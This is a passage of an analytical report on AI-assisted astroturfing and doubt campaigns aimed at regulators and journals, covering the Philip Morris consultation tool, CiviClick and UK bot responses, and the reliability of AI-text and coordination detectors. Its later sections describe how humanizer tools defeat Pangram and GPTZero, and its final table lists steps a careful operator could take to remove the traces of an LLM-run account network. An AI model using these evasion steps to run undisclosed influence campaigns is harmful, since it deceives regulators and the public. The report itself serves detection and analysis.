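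ChatGPT could make the concession without withdrawing anything it had said about the evidence. In a similar exchange about deaths from PM2.5, published in a journal, it ended by saying that the effect of current levels was "not known with certainty". That can be true even when the evidence of danger is strong, and the tobacco companies relied on this when they called the link between smoking and cancer an open question.

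Cox rejects the comparison. He told the Guardian that he has acknowledged the Council's support in all relevant publications, that the tool "has no axe to grind and no positions to push", and that he does not advocate waiting for certainty. He cited a trial as an example of the harm that correlations can do. Repeated correlations had led researchers to expect that a treatment would prevent lung cancer, but they stopped the trial in 1996 because the treatment had increased the risk. The newspaper later changed the article's headline, corrected some details and added a further statement from him.

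Adam Finkel, a former director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency, objects that Cox pressed ChatGPT only towards the conclusion that regulation is too protective. He adds that someone could equally train a chatbot to look for cases where governments regulate too little. A fair test of Cox's tool would therefore check whether it flags errors about as often in studies that find no harm as in studies of similar quality that do, because the errors it looks for can hide a real danger as well as create a false one. The Guardian's article doesn't mention such a test.

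The signs that distinguish a doubt campaign from honest dissent do not settle this case. The funding is public, and Cox can point to dangers he accepts, including lung cancer from smoking. Critics answer that his standard of proof would exclude much of the evidence on air pollution. The tool has had little visible influence so far. About 400 people had tried it by mid-2025, and a planned trial at the journal *Global Epidemiology* fell through because too few authors agreed to take part.

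### A climate paper with an AI as lead author

In March 2025, the journal *Science of Climate Change* published Cohler, Legates and colleagues' *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis*. The paper lists Grok 3, an LLM from Elon Musk's company xAI, as lead author and four people as co-authors. It argues that natural causes explain most of the warming and that carbon dioxide from human activity has a negligible effect.

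The argument relies heavily on selective use of real results. The paper mentions 27 reconstructions of the sun's past output but favours those with large variations, which leave less warming to attribute to carbon dioxide. It also repeatedly cites earlier work by one of its co-authors, Willie Soon. Its own figures contradict some of its reasoning. It says oceans and land absorb about 8 of the 10 billion tonnes of carbon that people emit each year. If so, nature is removing carbon dioxide from the air overall and cannot be the source of the increase.

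The journal accepted the paper 12 days after receiving it. When Science Feedback fact-checked the paper in *What is peer-review?*, it could not find the journal in several major databases of scientific literature. The journal's publisher is a group that opposes mainstream climate science. The journal's stated aim is to publish work that contradicts the hypotheses of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. These facts are better reasons to distrust the paper than the use of AI, since people could have written the same paper and had it accepted there.

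AI mattered more to the paper's publicity. An AFP report in Tuoi Tre News (2025) says that promoters presented the paper as neutral and strictly logical because an AI had written it, and that a blog post promoting it had more than a million views. An LLM has no professional reputation, but the promoters used its supposed lack of human bias as a credential. The claim of neutrality is weak because the human co-authors guided and edited what Grok wrote. They disclosed this in the paper, so they hid neither the synthetic text nor their own role.

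The authors called AFP's criticism a "baseless, politically motivated attack" and demanded an apology, according to Camp Constitution's *Scientists Demand Retraction of AFP Article, Challenge Critics to Public Debate*. Nobody seems to have measured whether the paper changed any reader's mind, and a million views of a blog post may have come mostly from people who already agreed with it.

### Letters to journal editors

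Scientific journals publish short letters in which readers criticise recent articles. Carlos Chaccour, a specialist in tropical diseases, became suspicious when a letter about his work cited another of his papers for a claim it did not contain. An article from McGill University reports that the letter's author, a physician who had never published one before, produced 84 letters on 58 topics in 2025. Another author published 234 letters in 2024 after none the previous year.

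In *Robot pen pals*, Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues then studied trends in published letters since 2005. They found abnormal growth from 2023 to 2025, much of it from a small group of authors who had moved from the bottom 5% of letter writers to the top 5%. They attribute this to generative AI, based on the timing and the implausible range of subjects. This evidence is persuasive for the group as a whole but does not prove that AI wrote any particular letter.

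The New York Times' *The Editor Got a Letter From ‘Dr. B.S.’* gives these authors' likely motive as lengthening their publication lists, and they do not appear to be running a doubt campaign. But a campaigner could also send letters to journals. Heidelbaugh, Lee and colleagues (2025), who edit a medical education journal, note that most biomedical journals have their letters indexed in databases such as Medline, where other researchers look for evidence. A manufacturer's allies could have AI draft a critical letter about every unwelcome study, then tell a regulator that the research had been repeatedly criticized in the scientific literature. All the signatures could be genuine, and some of the criticisms might be right.

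### Do chatbots repeat industry material?

Many people will never read a disputed study but will ask a chatbot about it. Industry-funded papers, sponsored articles and corporate web pages could all influence the answer, through the chatbot's training data or its web searches. Expose Tobacco's *Big Tobacco May Be Influencing AI-Generated Content Online* argues that this is already a danger with tobacco. The industry has put decades of misleading material online, often without clearly disclosing its funding, and a chatbot may repeat it without mentioning who paid for it.

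This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Expose Tobacco is a campaign group, and its article mostly describes what "may" or "could" happen. The article cites a rise in Reddit posts about nicotine pouches between 2019 and 2021, more than half of them favourable, but says a link to the industry is difficult to prove. It doesn't count how many chatbot answers repeated an industry claim. It also describes a promising AI tool for countering such claims. The tool, from the University of Bath, checks statements about tobacco and largely agreed with human experts in an early test.

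Cox's conversations are a small piece of evidence on the other side. ChatGPT began with the mainstream view of air pollution and made concessions only under sustained questioning. Cox described this resistance as a strong bias that patience could overcome. On a subject with a large scientific literature, a company's material competes with much independent research. Chatbots are probably more vulnerable on a new or obscure chemical, where the manufacturer may have written most of what is available.

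A chatbot could also mislead by trying to be fair. Weatherall and colleagues simulated an honest journalist who always reported one result from each side. Policymakers who relied on the journalist still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than those who saw all the evidence. A chatbot that gives equal space to both sides of a lopsided dispute might have the same effect, even if it had absorbed no industry material. Researchers could measure both problems by asking several chatbots the same questions about regulated products, tracing the sources behind each answer, and comparing the answers with independent reviews of all the evidence.

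## What happened when mass-produced comments reached regulators?

Almost anyone can respond to a public consultation, in which a government invites comments on a proposed rule. Campaigners have sent regulators tens of thousands of mass-produced comments this way, and in one case millions, but nobody has shown that such comments decided a rule. Campaigners often did not need AI to produce them. News outlets have blamed AI for mass comments in the EU, Southern California and the UK. Of these three cases, only the EU one has good evidence of AI-written text, and the people who sent those comments appear to have been real.

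### Campaigns that needed no LLM

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites' traffic over others'. It received more than 22 million comments. In 2021 the New York Attorney General's office concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million, using real people's names without their consent. A college student who supported the rules sent another 7.7 million under invented names. The commission's majority had proposed the repeal before any of these comments arrived, and approved it in December 2017.

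Regulators have also received mass-produced comments on health rules, which are closer to technical risks than net neutrality is, and not all of these comments took industry's side. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration received about 255,000 automated comments that opposed flavoured vapes and favoured regulation.

Other campaigns recruited real people and gave them a standard text. Campaigns supplied 665,989 of the 668,433 responses to the UK's consultation on plain cigarette packaging, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). Health charities ran some of these campaigns, so the total is a poor measure of the tobacco industry's own reach. In a US consultation on menthol cigarettes, 77,445 comments followed standard letters traceable to tobacco companies. A platform run by a subsidiary of the cigarette maker Reynolds American produced 54,835 of those comments,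 according to Génération sans tabac's *United States*.

The closest precedent for the EU case is a European Commission consultation on tobacco rules, which received more than 85,000 responses at the end of 2010, a record at the time. Only 2,320 respondents openly declared a link to the tobacco industry. According to the French anti-smoking site Génération sans tabac, later analysis traced a large share of the other responses to industry campaigns in Poland and Italy.

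### The Philip Morris tool in the EU consultation

In May 2026 the European Commission asked for views on revising its laws on tobacco products and tobacco advertising. It published a call for evidence, which accepted free-form comments, and a separate questionnaire. The Commission's *Commission launches public consultation on revision of the EU Tobacco rules* (2026) describes the two as complementary, but news reports often treat them as one.

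This may be one reason why the published totals differ. Beckett's *A story of two consultations* reports 82,087 responses to the call for evidence and 41,694 to the questionnaire, and Eunews' *Tobacco* (2026) also reports more than 82,000. The common figure of 80,000 is therefore the first total, rounded. The figure of 88,000 in Génération sans tabac's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) is probably a mistake. All of these totals are unusually large, since 97% of similar consultations attract fewer than 1,000 responses.

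Two Dutch news organisations, the investigative programme Pointer and the broadcaster NOS, analysed more than 65,000 of the responses to the call for evidence, from 15 countries. They used their own statistical models and Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and judged 35% of the responses very likely to be entirely AI-written. This and the national figures below depend on the detector's accuracy. The 35% figure comes from Pointer's own article, as quoted in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026), and matches the count of 22,500 responses in Génération sans tabac's account. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* gives about 30%. Portugal had the highest share, followed by the Netherlands with 71% of 786 responses and France with 68%.

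The journalists traced most of the Dutch AI-written responses to "Your Voice, Your Choice", a campaign by Philip Morris International. Posters in tobacco shops had a QR code linking to an online tool, which the company also promoted on the website of IQOS, its heated tobacco brand. The tool asked users whether they smoked, which products they used and what they wanted from the law. It then wrote a response in the first person, ready to send to the Commission.

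The tool's questions steered users towards opposing stricter rules. Only one of the "important aspects" that users could pick from a list led to an argument for stricter rules. The list had 12 entries according to NL Times' *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated* (2026), and 11 according to Génération sans tabac's first report. All the optional "further concerns" were against regulation. When the journalists ran automated tests, the tool often added arguments that had not been selected, such as that stricter rules could backfire or that other nicotine products do less harm than cigarettes.

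The journalists linked 370 responses to the tool with high confidence, and only six of those supported tighter regulation. Most of these people probably opposed new restrictions before they scanned the code, because the company recruited them in tobacco shops and through its product's website. The count therefore doesn't show that the tool changed anyone's mind. The arguments that users didn't request are better evidence of steering, because they put the company's reasoning into letters from people who may never have considered it.

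### How much of the flood came from the tool?

NL Times reports that nine in ten Dutch-language responses appear to come from the company's system, but the detector classified only 71% of Dutch responses as fully AI-written. Both figures could be right if many users edited their drafts enough to change that classification, or if the nine in ten refers to a different group of responses. The 370 high-confidence cases are a safer minimum for the number of responses that came from the tool. If all of them came from the Netherlands, they make up 47% of the country's responses.

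The evidence is weaker for the other 14 countries. Génération sans tabac attributes almost all the AI-written responses to Philip Morris's tool, but the Pointer passages that Torbidoni quotes link only the Dutch ones to it. Some people presumably used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot without any company's involvement, and other companies may also have contributed. *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* (Synhaeve, 2026), a motion in the Dutch parliament, states that British American Tobacco used a comparable tool, but a politician's motion is not an independent finding.

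Pointer's own percentages suggest that AI was not the main reason for the huge number of responses, although Pointer concluded that it was. If 35% of some 65,000 responses were AI-written, about 42,000 were written at least partly by people, which is more than 40 times what most consultations receive. The 2010 consultation drew slightly more responses than the 2026 call for evidence, without any LLM. AI probably made it easier for customers to take part and gave each letter its own wording, but tobacco companies had shown long before that they could mobilise people on this scale.

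### The company's defence and the Dutch ruling

Philip Morris says its users kept full control because they could edit the text and decide whether to send it. According to DutchNews, the company denied steering anyone and said it had used standard AI settings to make the texts readable. Torbidoni reports that the company also accused anti-tobacco lobbyists of trying to discredit thousands of citizens whose views they found inconvenient.

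Part of this defence is sound. Nothing in the investigation suggests that the company invented the senders or signed for them without permission, although DutchNews describes the responses as fake "citizen" responses. People who oppose a ban on flavoured vapes are entitled to say so, and to have help with the writing. The defence is weaker on sponsorship. The campaign named Philip Morris only in small print, and the letters the Commission received looked as if citizens had written them alone. Rik Joosen, an expert on EU lobbying at Leiden University, told the journalists that the tool had got citizens to participate, but not with their own "genuine, and unsteered voice".

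In June, a group of Dutch doctors complained about Philip Morris's campaign to the Advertising Code Committee, the country's advertising watchdog. The committee ruled on 7 August 2026 that the campaign broke the ban on tobacco advertising, according to Génération sans tabac's *Netherlands* (2026). Philip Morris had argued that its material was neutral and factual, but the committee found that the posters, flyers and website consistently promoted heated tobacco, vapes and nicotine pouches as better and less harmful alternatives to cigarettes. TabakNee's *Your Choice Campaign PMI is Prohibited Advertising* (2026) reports that the committee also concluded that the campaign and the AI tool strongly steered people. TabakNee is an anti-tobacco site, but it quotes the decision at some length.

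The committee ruled on advertising and did not decide whether a company may write citizens' comments for them. DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules* quotes the watchdog as saying that presenting the messages as a call for public consultation "does not detract from their commercial character". A company that sold nothing covered by an advertising ban, or that avoided praising its products, might therefore run a similar tool without breaking the same rule.

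The ruling also came weeks after the call for evidence had closed, when the company had already taken the tool offline. The committee recommended that Philip Morris stop advertising in this way. The complainants' lawyer says that breaking the advertising ban is a criminal offence, but the committee is not a criminal court. Health groups and their lawyers also complained to the Dutch data protection authority about the sensitive information the tool collected on people's nicotine use, and took the matter to the product safety authority.

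The campaign's effect on the law is still unknown. The Commission condemned the alleged attempts to steer responses and said it would consider AI campaigns when weighing those responses. The questionnaire closed on 14 August, and Génération sans tabac's *Revision of European tobacco directives* says the Commission was expected to propose legislation by the end of the year.

The campaign may have hurt the people it recruited. Beckett, who writes for a site that favours safer alternatives to cigarettes, complains that the Commission left the call for evidence out of its summary of the consultation. In his view, the questionnaire gave people no way to support strict rules for cigarettes while opposing them for vapes, a distinction that many had drawn in the free-text responses. The Commission may have left out the call for evidence simply because it was separate from the questionnaire. But officials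 may also have given the letters less weight because a tobacco company had drafted so many of them.

### Twenty thousand messages in Southern California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against new rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency had worked on the rules for nearly two years. The rules would have put a fee on gas appliances and set targets for electric heat pumps to make up 30% of manufacturers' heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036. The agency expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 early deaths by cutting nitrogen oxides, which form smog.

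The agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules before the vote, compared with the fewer than ten comments an agenda item usually attracts. The Los Angeles Times found through public records requests that the emails were sent through CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". GovTech also ran the story, under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The headline is stronger than the article, which says it is not clear how the campaign used AI.

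CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied that the company had used AI to write these messages. He confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages, Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. A Sierra Club campaigner who supported the rules told Takemura he was highly sceptical of the denial. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter, such as CiviClick's records of how it produced the messages.

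It is also unclear who paid for the campaign. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for it but did not answer the newspaper's questions about its funding or cost. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which publicly opposed the rules. That connection is a reason to investigate the utility's role, but it does not prove that the utility paid for the emails.

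### Did the people named on the emails send them?

Agency staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

Three denials are enough to justify an investigation, but they cannot show how common the problem was. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample of everyone named, the true share who would deny sending a message could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were not a random sample, because 167 others did not answer. People alarmed to find their names on messages they had not sent may have been more likely to reply than people who had sent one and forgotten it. The agency said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

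Staff also noticed an email thanking the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages supposedly from different people came from the same CiviClick address, which could be innocent if the platform sends emails on its users' behalf. Clevinger says that CiviClick contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database, or about 25 for every message sent to the agency. That response rate is plausible for people who had already shown an interest in such campaigns, so the number of messages alone does not show that the company invented senders.

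Takemura reports similar complaints about campaigns elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline and found that the supposed senders had not written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments against air quality rules. Those comments had arrived through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI features. It is not clear that AI wrote the messages in either case.

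### Did the emails change the vote?

Two members changing sides would have reversed the vote, so the emails could have changed the outcome. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink went further, saying in a sponsored article in a trade magazine that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he sells such campaigns and had an interest in saying so.

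Board members were under other pressures too. Klink says almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The region's federal prosecutor, appointed by President Trump, had warned the board that he would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. A federal appeals court had already struck down the city of Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the board's meeting, and many of the opponents were worried about the cost of new appliances and the strain on the electricity grid. No board member appears to have said publicly that the emails changed their vote, so it is unclear how much the emails affected the outcome.

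Klink's public case against the rules was also about cost, and he did not dispute that nitrogen oxides are harmful. A campaign can defeat a rule on a technical risk without casting doubt on the risk, so mass comments are useful to an industry even when the science is too well established to attack.

Environmental groups have asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate possible fraud. Neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura's article appeared, after the agency discussed the matter at a March 2026 board meeting.

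### The UK's 90,835 bots

The British case had clearer evidence of fake comments but less evidence of AI. From October to December 2023, the UK government consulted the public on ending tobacco sales to anyone born in or after 2009 and on reducing youth vaping. It received 118,756 responses. Officials attributed 90,835 of them to bots and analysed the remaining 27,921, according to the government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024).

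Officials looked at how each response had arrived and flagged those with data that a person filling in the form by hand could not have produced. Many of the flagged responses were duplicates sent in rapid succession from a few internet addresses.

Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath later obtained more details through a freedom of information request. Their study, published in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026, found that all the flagged responses contained only multiple-choice answers. All but two answered just three questions, and more than 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, all but two also claimed to have heard about the consultation on social media.

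The fake responses would have made it seem that 81.3% of respondents opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, when 79.6% of the remaining respondents were in favour. The UK government removed the fake responses before its analysis and went ahead with a ban. Its announcement of the plan, *Disposable vapes banned to protect children's health*, cited support of nearly 70% in the consultation. That figure refers to an outright ban, whereas Maani and Gilmore's 79.6% refers to restrictions in general.

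Nobody has shown that AI was involved, although *The Guardian* and Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, both described the senders as AI bots. A short script of the kind programmers have used for decades could have ticked the same boxes 90,000 times. An LLM could have written that script, but the responses themselves contain no sentences. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls the interference automated and does not attribute it to AI.

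The sender is also unknown. Maani and Gilmore write that they cannot determine the source, intent or commercial sponsorship from the information they have. They consider the pattern consistent with earlier tobacco industry campaigns, but it would also fit a vape seller acting alone, or an individual with a strong opinion and some programming skill.

Maani and Gilmore could not check even the classification, because officials refused to release the technical data behind it, citing exemptions for national security and law enforcement. A large error still seems unlikely, since tens of thousands of people probably would not all answer the same few questions and skip the rest.

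A health department spokesperson said that the department's controls had worked effectively, and in this case they did, but the bots were crude. They left all 27 of the form's optional text boxes empty. With an LLM, whoever ran them could have filled in a few boxes differently each time, and could have sent the responses slowly from many addresses. Maani told *The Guardian* that "what we can't catch, we don't know about". This also limits what anyone can conclude from the known cases, in which somebody made a mistake, left a visible trail or boasted about the work.

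### A disputed consultation on tobacco tax

In late 2025 the European Commission consulted on a plan to raise minimum taxes on tobacco and extend them to newer nicotine products. It received about 18,480 responses, most of them hostile. The consultancy Impact Unfiltered told Politico that thousands of them used terms the tobacco industry had created, such as "harm reduction" and "illicit trade". David Boublil, a Commission tax official, later said that some responses were probably coordinated and did not necessarily represent individual views. Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback* reports that some submissions in the names of public health experts were believed to be fake.

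The Critic's *Disengaging from the stakeholders*, an opinion piece hostile to the planned taxes, answers several of these points well. Public health specialists have used the term "harm reduction" for decades, and an ordinary vape user could easily complain about illicit trade. The piece cites an analysis by Clearing the Air, the site that published Beckett's article. That analysis found fewer than 1,500 uses of each phrase, while Impact Unfiltered had claimed more than 6,000. It also found little repeated text and no suspicious bursts of submissions. Respondents had to open an account with an email address and a second form of verification, which makes it more work to submit comments under thousands of fake identities.

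Researchers at the University of Bath reached a different conclusion from almost the same set of responses. *Patterns of influence in EU tobacco tax directive consultation* (2026), a conference abstract, reports several large groups of nearly identical submissions, especially in countries with active tobacco or nicotine lobbies. The abstract does not give their sizes. Since the responses are public, the two teams could settle much of their disagreement by publishing the duplicates they found and their rule for counting them.

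Even if the responses were coordinated, that would not make them false. According to Clearing the Air, 99.9% of the 473,461 responses to a 2021 EU consultation on corporate governance came through forms set up by large campaign groups such as Friends of the Earth. Anyone who discards the tobacco tax responses because people shared a link or copied a text would have to discard those too. Submissions in the names of experts who never wrote them would be much more serious, but nobody seems to have established how many there were or who sent them.

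### Ohio's energy comments

Ohio officials have received apparently fake comments that promote fossil fuels and attack clean energy, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026). Some used real people's names without their permission, and others used the names of people who do not exist. State regulators have done little in response, and campaigners for clean energy and open government expect the comments to continue. A comment in a stolen name is deceptive whoever wrote it, so regulators could act on such comments without first proving that AI was involved.

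### The cases compared

The evidence differs between cases and between parts of the same case. "Not established" in the table means that the claim lacks good public evidence, though it may still be true.

| Consultation | Synthetic text | False identity | Hidden sponsorship | Known effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US net neutrality, 2017 | No LLM needed | Yes, in nearly 18 million comments | Yes, behind the broadband industry's share | None shown. The repeal was already planned |
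| UK plain packaging | No LLM needed | Not established | Varied between campaigns | None shown |
| US flavoured vapes, 2018 | No LLM needed | Likely, since the comments were automated | Not established | None shown |
| UK vaping, 2023 | Not established. No free text | Yes, in 90,835 responses | Not established. Sender unknown | None. Officials removed the responses |
| Southern California gas appliances, 2025 | Not established. CiviClick denies it | Three people denied sending messages. Scale unknown | Yes. The client remains undisclosed | Possible. The board rejected the rules 7–5 |
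| EU tobacco tax, 2025 | Not established | Suspected in some experts' names | Disputed | None shown |
| EU tobacco products and advertising, 2026 | Yes, in about 35% of the responses analysed | Not established. The tool's users appear to be real | Yes. Philip Morris appeared only in small print | Not yet known |
| Ohio energy, 2026 | Not established | Reported | Not established | None shown |

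## Can a synthetic campaign be detected?

Researchers can often detect a synthetic campaign if its operators are careless. The best text detectors recognise most undisguised AI-written text, and network analysis can find accounts that post the same words at the same time. Operators who make an effort can evade much of this detection, and neither method identifies who paid for the campaign.

### Text, accounts and coordination

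A detector can examine the words, the account that posted them, or how a group of accounts behaves together. Text detectors estimate whether an AI system wrote a passage. Bot detection looks for signs that software runs an account, such as automatically reposting anything with a certain hashtag. Coordination analysis compares accounts for similarities too close to be chance.

| What the detector looks for | Synthetic text | False identity | Hidden sponsorship |
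|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written text | Yes, with some errors | No. Real people use AI, and a fake person's letter may have a human author | No |
| Automated accounts | No. Software can post text that a person wrote | Sometimes, but real people also automate their accounts | No |
| Coordination between accounts | No | Sometimes, if one operator controls many accounts | It can suggest that there is an organiser, but not who it is |

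### How often text detectors are wrong

Pangram uses a neural network trained to tell human and AI writing apart. GPTZero, a competitor, measures how predictable the words in a passage are and how much that predictability varies. Both can produce false positives, where they flag human writing as AI, and false negatives, where they miss AI writing.

Epoch AI tested the versions of three AI-text detectors available in June 2026 on 495 passages that established authors had written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19. All three detected nearly all the text that recent LLMs wrote from a short, simple prompt.

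The detectors did worse when Epoch AI gave an LLM five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style. One detector, Pangram, missed 10% of these imitations overall and 25% of those in scientific writing. A campaigner could imitate a toxicologist's papers in the same way, so detectors may be least reliable on the technical objections that take officials longest to answer.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a much larger test of false positives, in which Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period that the researchers treated as free of AI text. But Pangram caught only about 71% of the AI text in a set of non-English samples. If it missed as much in the Dutch, French and Portuguese responses to the EU tobacco consultation, the journalists' figure of 35% is too low.

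Detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 it had labelled as human. GPTZero gave a different label to 118 of the 1,000 articles, and 108 of those were ones it labelled as human and Pangram had labelled as AI. Estimates of how much AI text a newspaper prints therefore depend partly on which detector researchers choose.

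### Short, edited and disguised text

Many comments to regulators are only a sentence or two long, so a detector has little text to analyze. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested detectors on 1,992 human passages and matching AI versions. At a middle setting, one detector, Pangram, flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which LLM wrote them. Among texts under 50 words, its false-positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews, apparently at a more sensitive setting. That figure is rough because the study had only 160 human passages that short.

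An AI detector can give the same words different verdicts depending on the surrounding text. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) says a reader accused him of using AI in an old essay. Pangram labelled a section of about 300 words as entirely AI-written, with high confidence. When he submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram labelled it entirely human, also with high confidence. He says he never uses AI to write or edit.

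Detectors can also flag text that a person wrote and an LLM only edited. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had an LLM improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, though it had flagged none of the 2013 to 2015 abstracts before editing. The LLM did rewrite the sentences, so these flags are not exactly mistakes, but the ideas were still the authors' own.

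Karr and colleagues then ran the AI-edited and AI-written abstracts through Undetectable AI, a commercial tool that rewrites text to avoid detection. Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of the rewritten abstracts. These detectors are therefore much more likely to flag an honest person who accepts an LLM's edits than a campaigner who pays for a tool like Undetectable AI.

Some tools disguise text less well. Jabarian and Imas used a different tool, StealthGPT, and Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True*, also found that success varies widely between tools, and that the tools often change numbers, names or quotations. A campaigner whose letters cite real studies would have to recheck the letters after disguising them, which takes longer than generating them.

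A detection rate also depends on which verdicts count as AI. Some detectors can return a "mixed" verdict for text that seems part human and part AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false positives on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, but that rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted GPTZero's mixed verdicts as AI and accepted less confident verdicts.

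### What a flag is worth

Even when a detector's error rates are known, the chance that a flag is right depends on what share of the text is AI-generated. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments and runs a detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. These rates are invented for simple arithmetic.

| | If 2% of comments are AI-written | If 35% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
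| AI-written comments | 200 | 3,500 |
| AI-written comments flagged | 180 | 3,150 |
| Human-written comments flagged | 98 | 65 |
| Share of flags that are right | 65% | 98% |

In the first case, the agency would wrongly suspect 98 people, more than a third of everyone it flagged. The detector is equally good in both cases, but the first has far more human comments that could be wrongly flagged and far fewer AI comments to find.

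The false-positive rate matters most when AI text is rare. If 2% of comments were AI-generated and the detector wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the human ones, close to Pangram's rate on the control web pages, about 99% of flags would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 2.5% of them, Pangram's rate for very short restaurant reviews, only 42% of flags would be correct.

An agency can estimate the total amount of AI text more safely than it can accuse any one person. If it knows the detector's error rates, it can correct the count:

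true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (share of AI text caught − false-positive rate)

In the second case, the detector flags 32.15% of the comments. Subtracting 1% and dividing by 89% gives the true figure of 35%.

The agency could measure the false-positive rate on its own kind of text by running the detector on comments it received before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, did a similar check when it screened submissions with Pangram, by also testing papers that a comparable conference had accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT. The share of AI text that a detector catches is harder to measure, since a campaigner won't reveal which model they used or how they disguised the text.

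### How copied messages give hired posters away

Coordination analysis doesn't depend on who or what wrote the text. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) starts from a problem for anyone who hires people to post. The organiser wants each account to look like a separate, sincere citizen, but the hired posters usually care less about the cause and have many accounts to run, so they copy messages and post them from several accounts at once. Supervising them closely enough to prevent this is expensive.

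The researchers turned this into a simple test for Twitter. They linked two accounts if both posted the same original message within one minute of each other (co-tweeting). They also linked accounts that retweeted the same message within a minute of each other at least ten times. They counted an account as detected if it was linked to any other.

They applied the test to 33 campaigns that had each produced at least 50,000 tweets. On average, it detected 74% of the accounts in a campaign. For Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election, it detected more than 80%, while wrongly flagging about 1% of ordinary users. To make the comparison demanding, the researchers chose users in the same country who were about as active as the campaign's accounts. In a second comparison, they chose users who had also posted on the same topics.

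The campaigns' accounts were also busiest during office hours and quieter on the target country's days off, whereas ordinary users posted more in the evening. A German campaign in which volunteers encouraged one another to get vaccinated against COVID-19 looked much like the ordinary users, although some of its members coordinated openly.

In a debate with 100,000 sincere users, a method that wrongly flags 1% of them would flag 1,000 people, possibly more than the whole campaign employs. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, add that political communities normally show some coordination, so forcing a yes-or-no answer can exaggerate the number of campaign accounts. Schoch and colleagues object that Vargas's team compared the campaigns with groups such as members of Congress, whose staff often run their accounts. Schoch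 and colleagues describe their own method as a first step in detection, which seems the right use for it.

### When an LLM rewords every message

Schoch's test relies most on finding the same message on several accounts, but an LLM can easily write a different message for each one. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes a network of at least 400 accounts on X that worked this way. The accounts mostly praised members of the second Trump administration, including the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and some replied approvingly to posts about alleged vaccine injuries. Alethea reports that the varied wording made the network harder for its own detection software to find.

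Several other traces survived, however. An operator could remove most of them with a little more work.

| What Alethea found | What a more careful operator could do |
|---|---|
| Batches of accounts that opened on the same day | Open them over several months, or buy old ones |
| Stolen profile pictures, a few of them on more than one account | Generate a different face for each account |
| Posts mostly on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. US Eastern time | Schedule some for evenings and weekends |
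| Only replies to other people's posts | Have the accounts publish posts of their own |
| An LLM's error message, and the hashtag #Trump2021 | Have a second AI system check each post |
| Accounts that both praised and attacked the television presenter Rachel Maddow | Give each account a record of its earlier opinions |
| The same adjectives, such as "honest" and "transparent", for the same official | Vary the adjectives, while still promoting the official |

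The last trace is the hardest to remove, because a campaign's accounts are only useful if they push the same message. But sincere supporters of a cause also push the same message, often in similar words picked up from one another.

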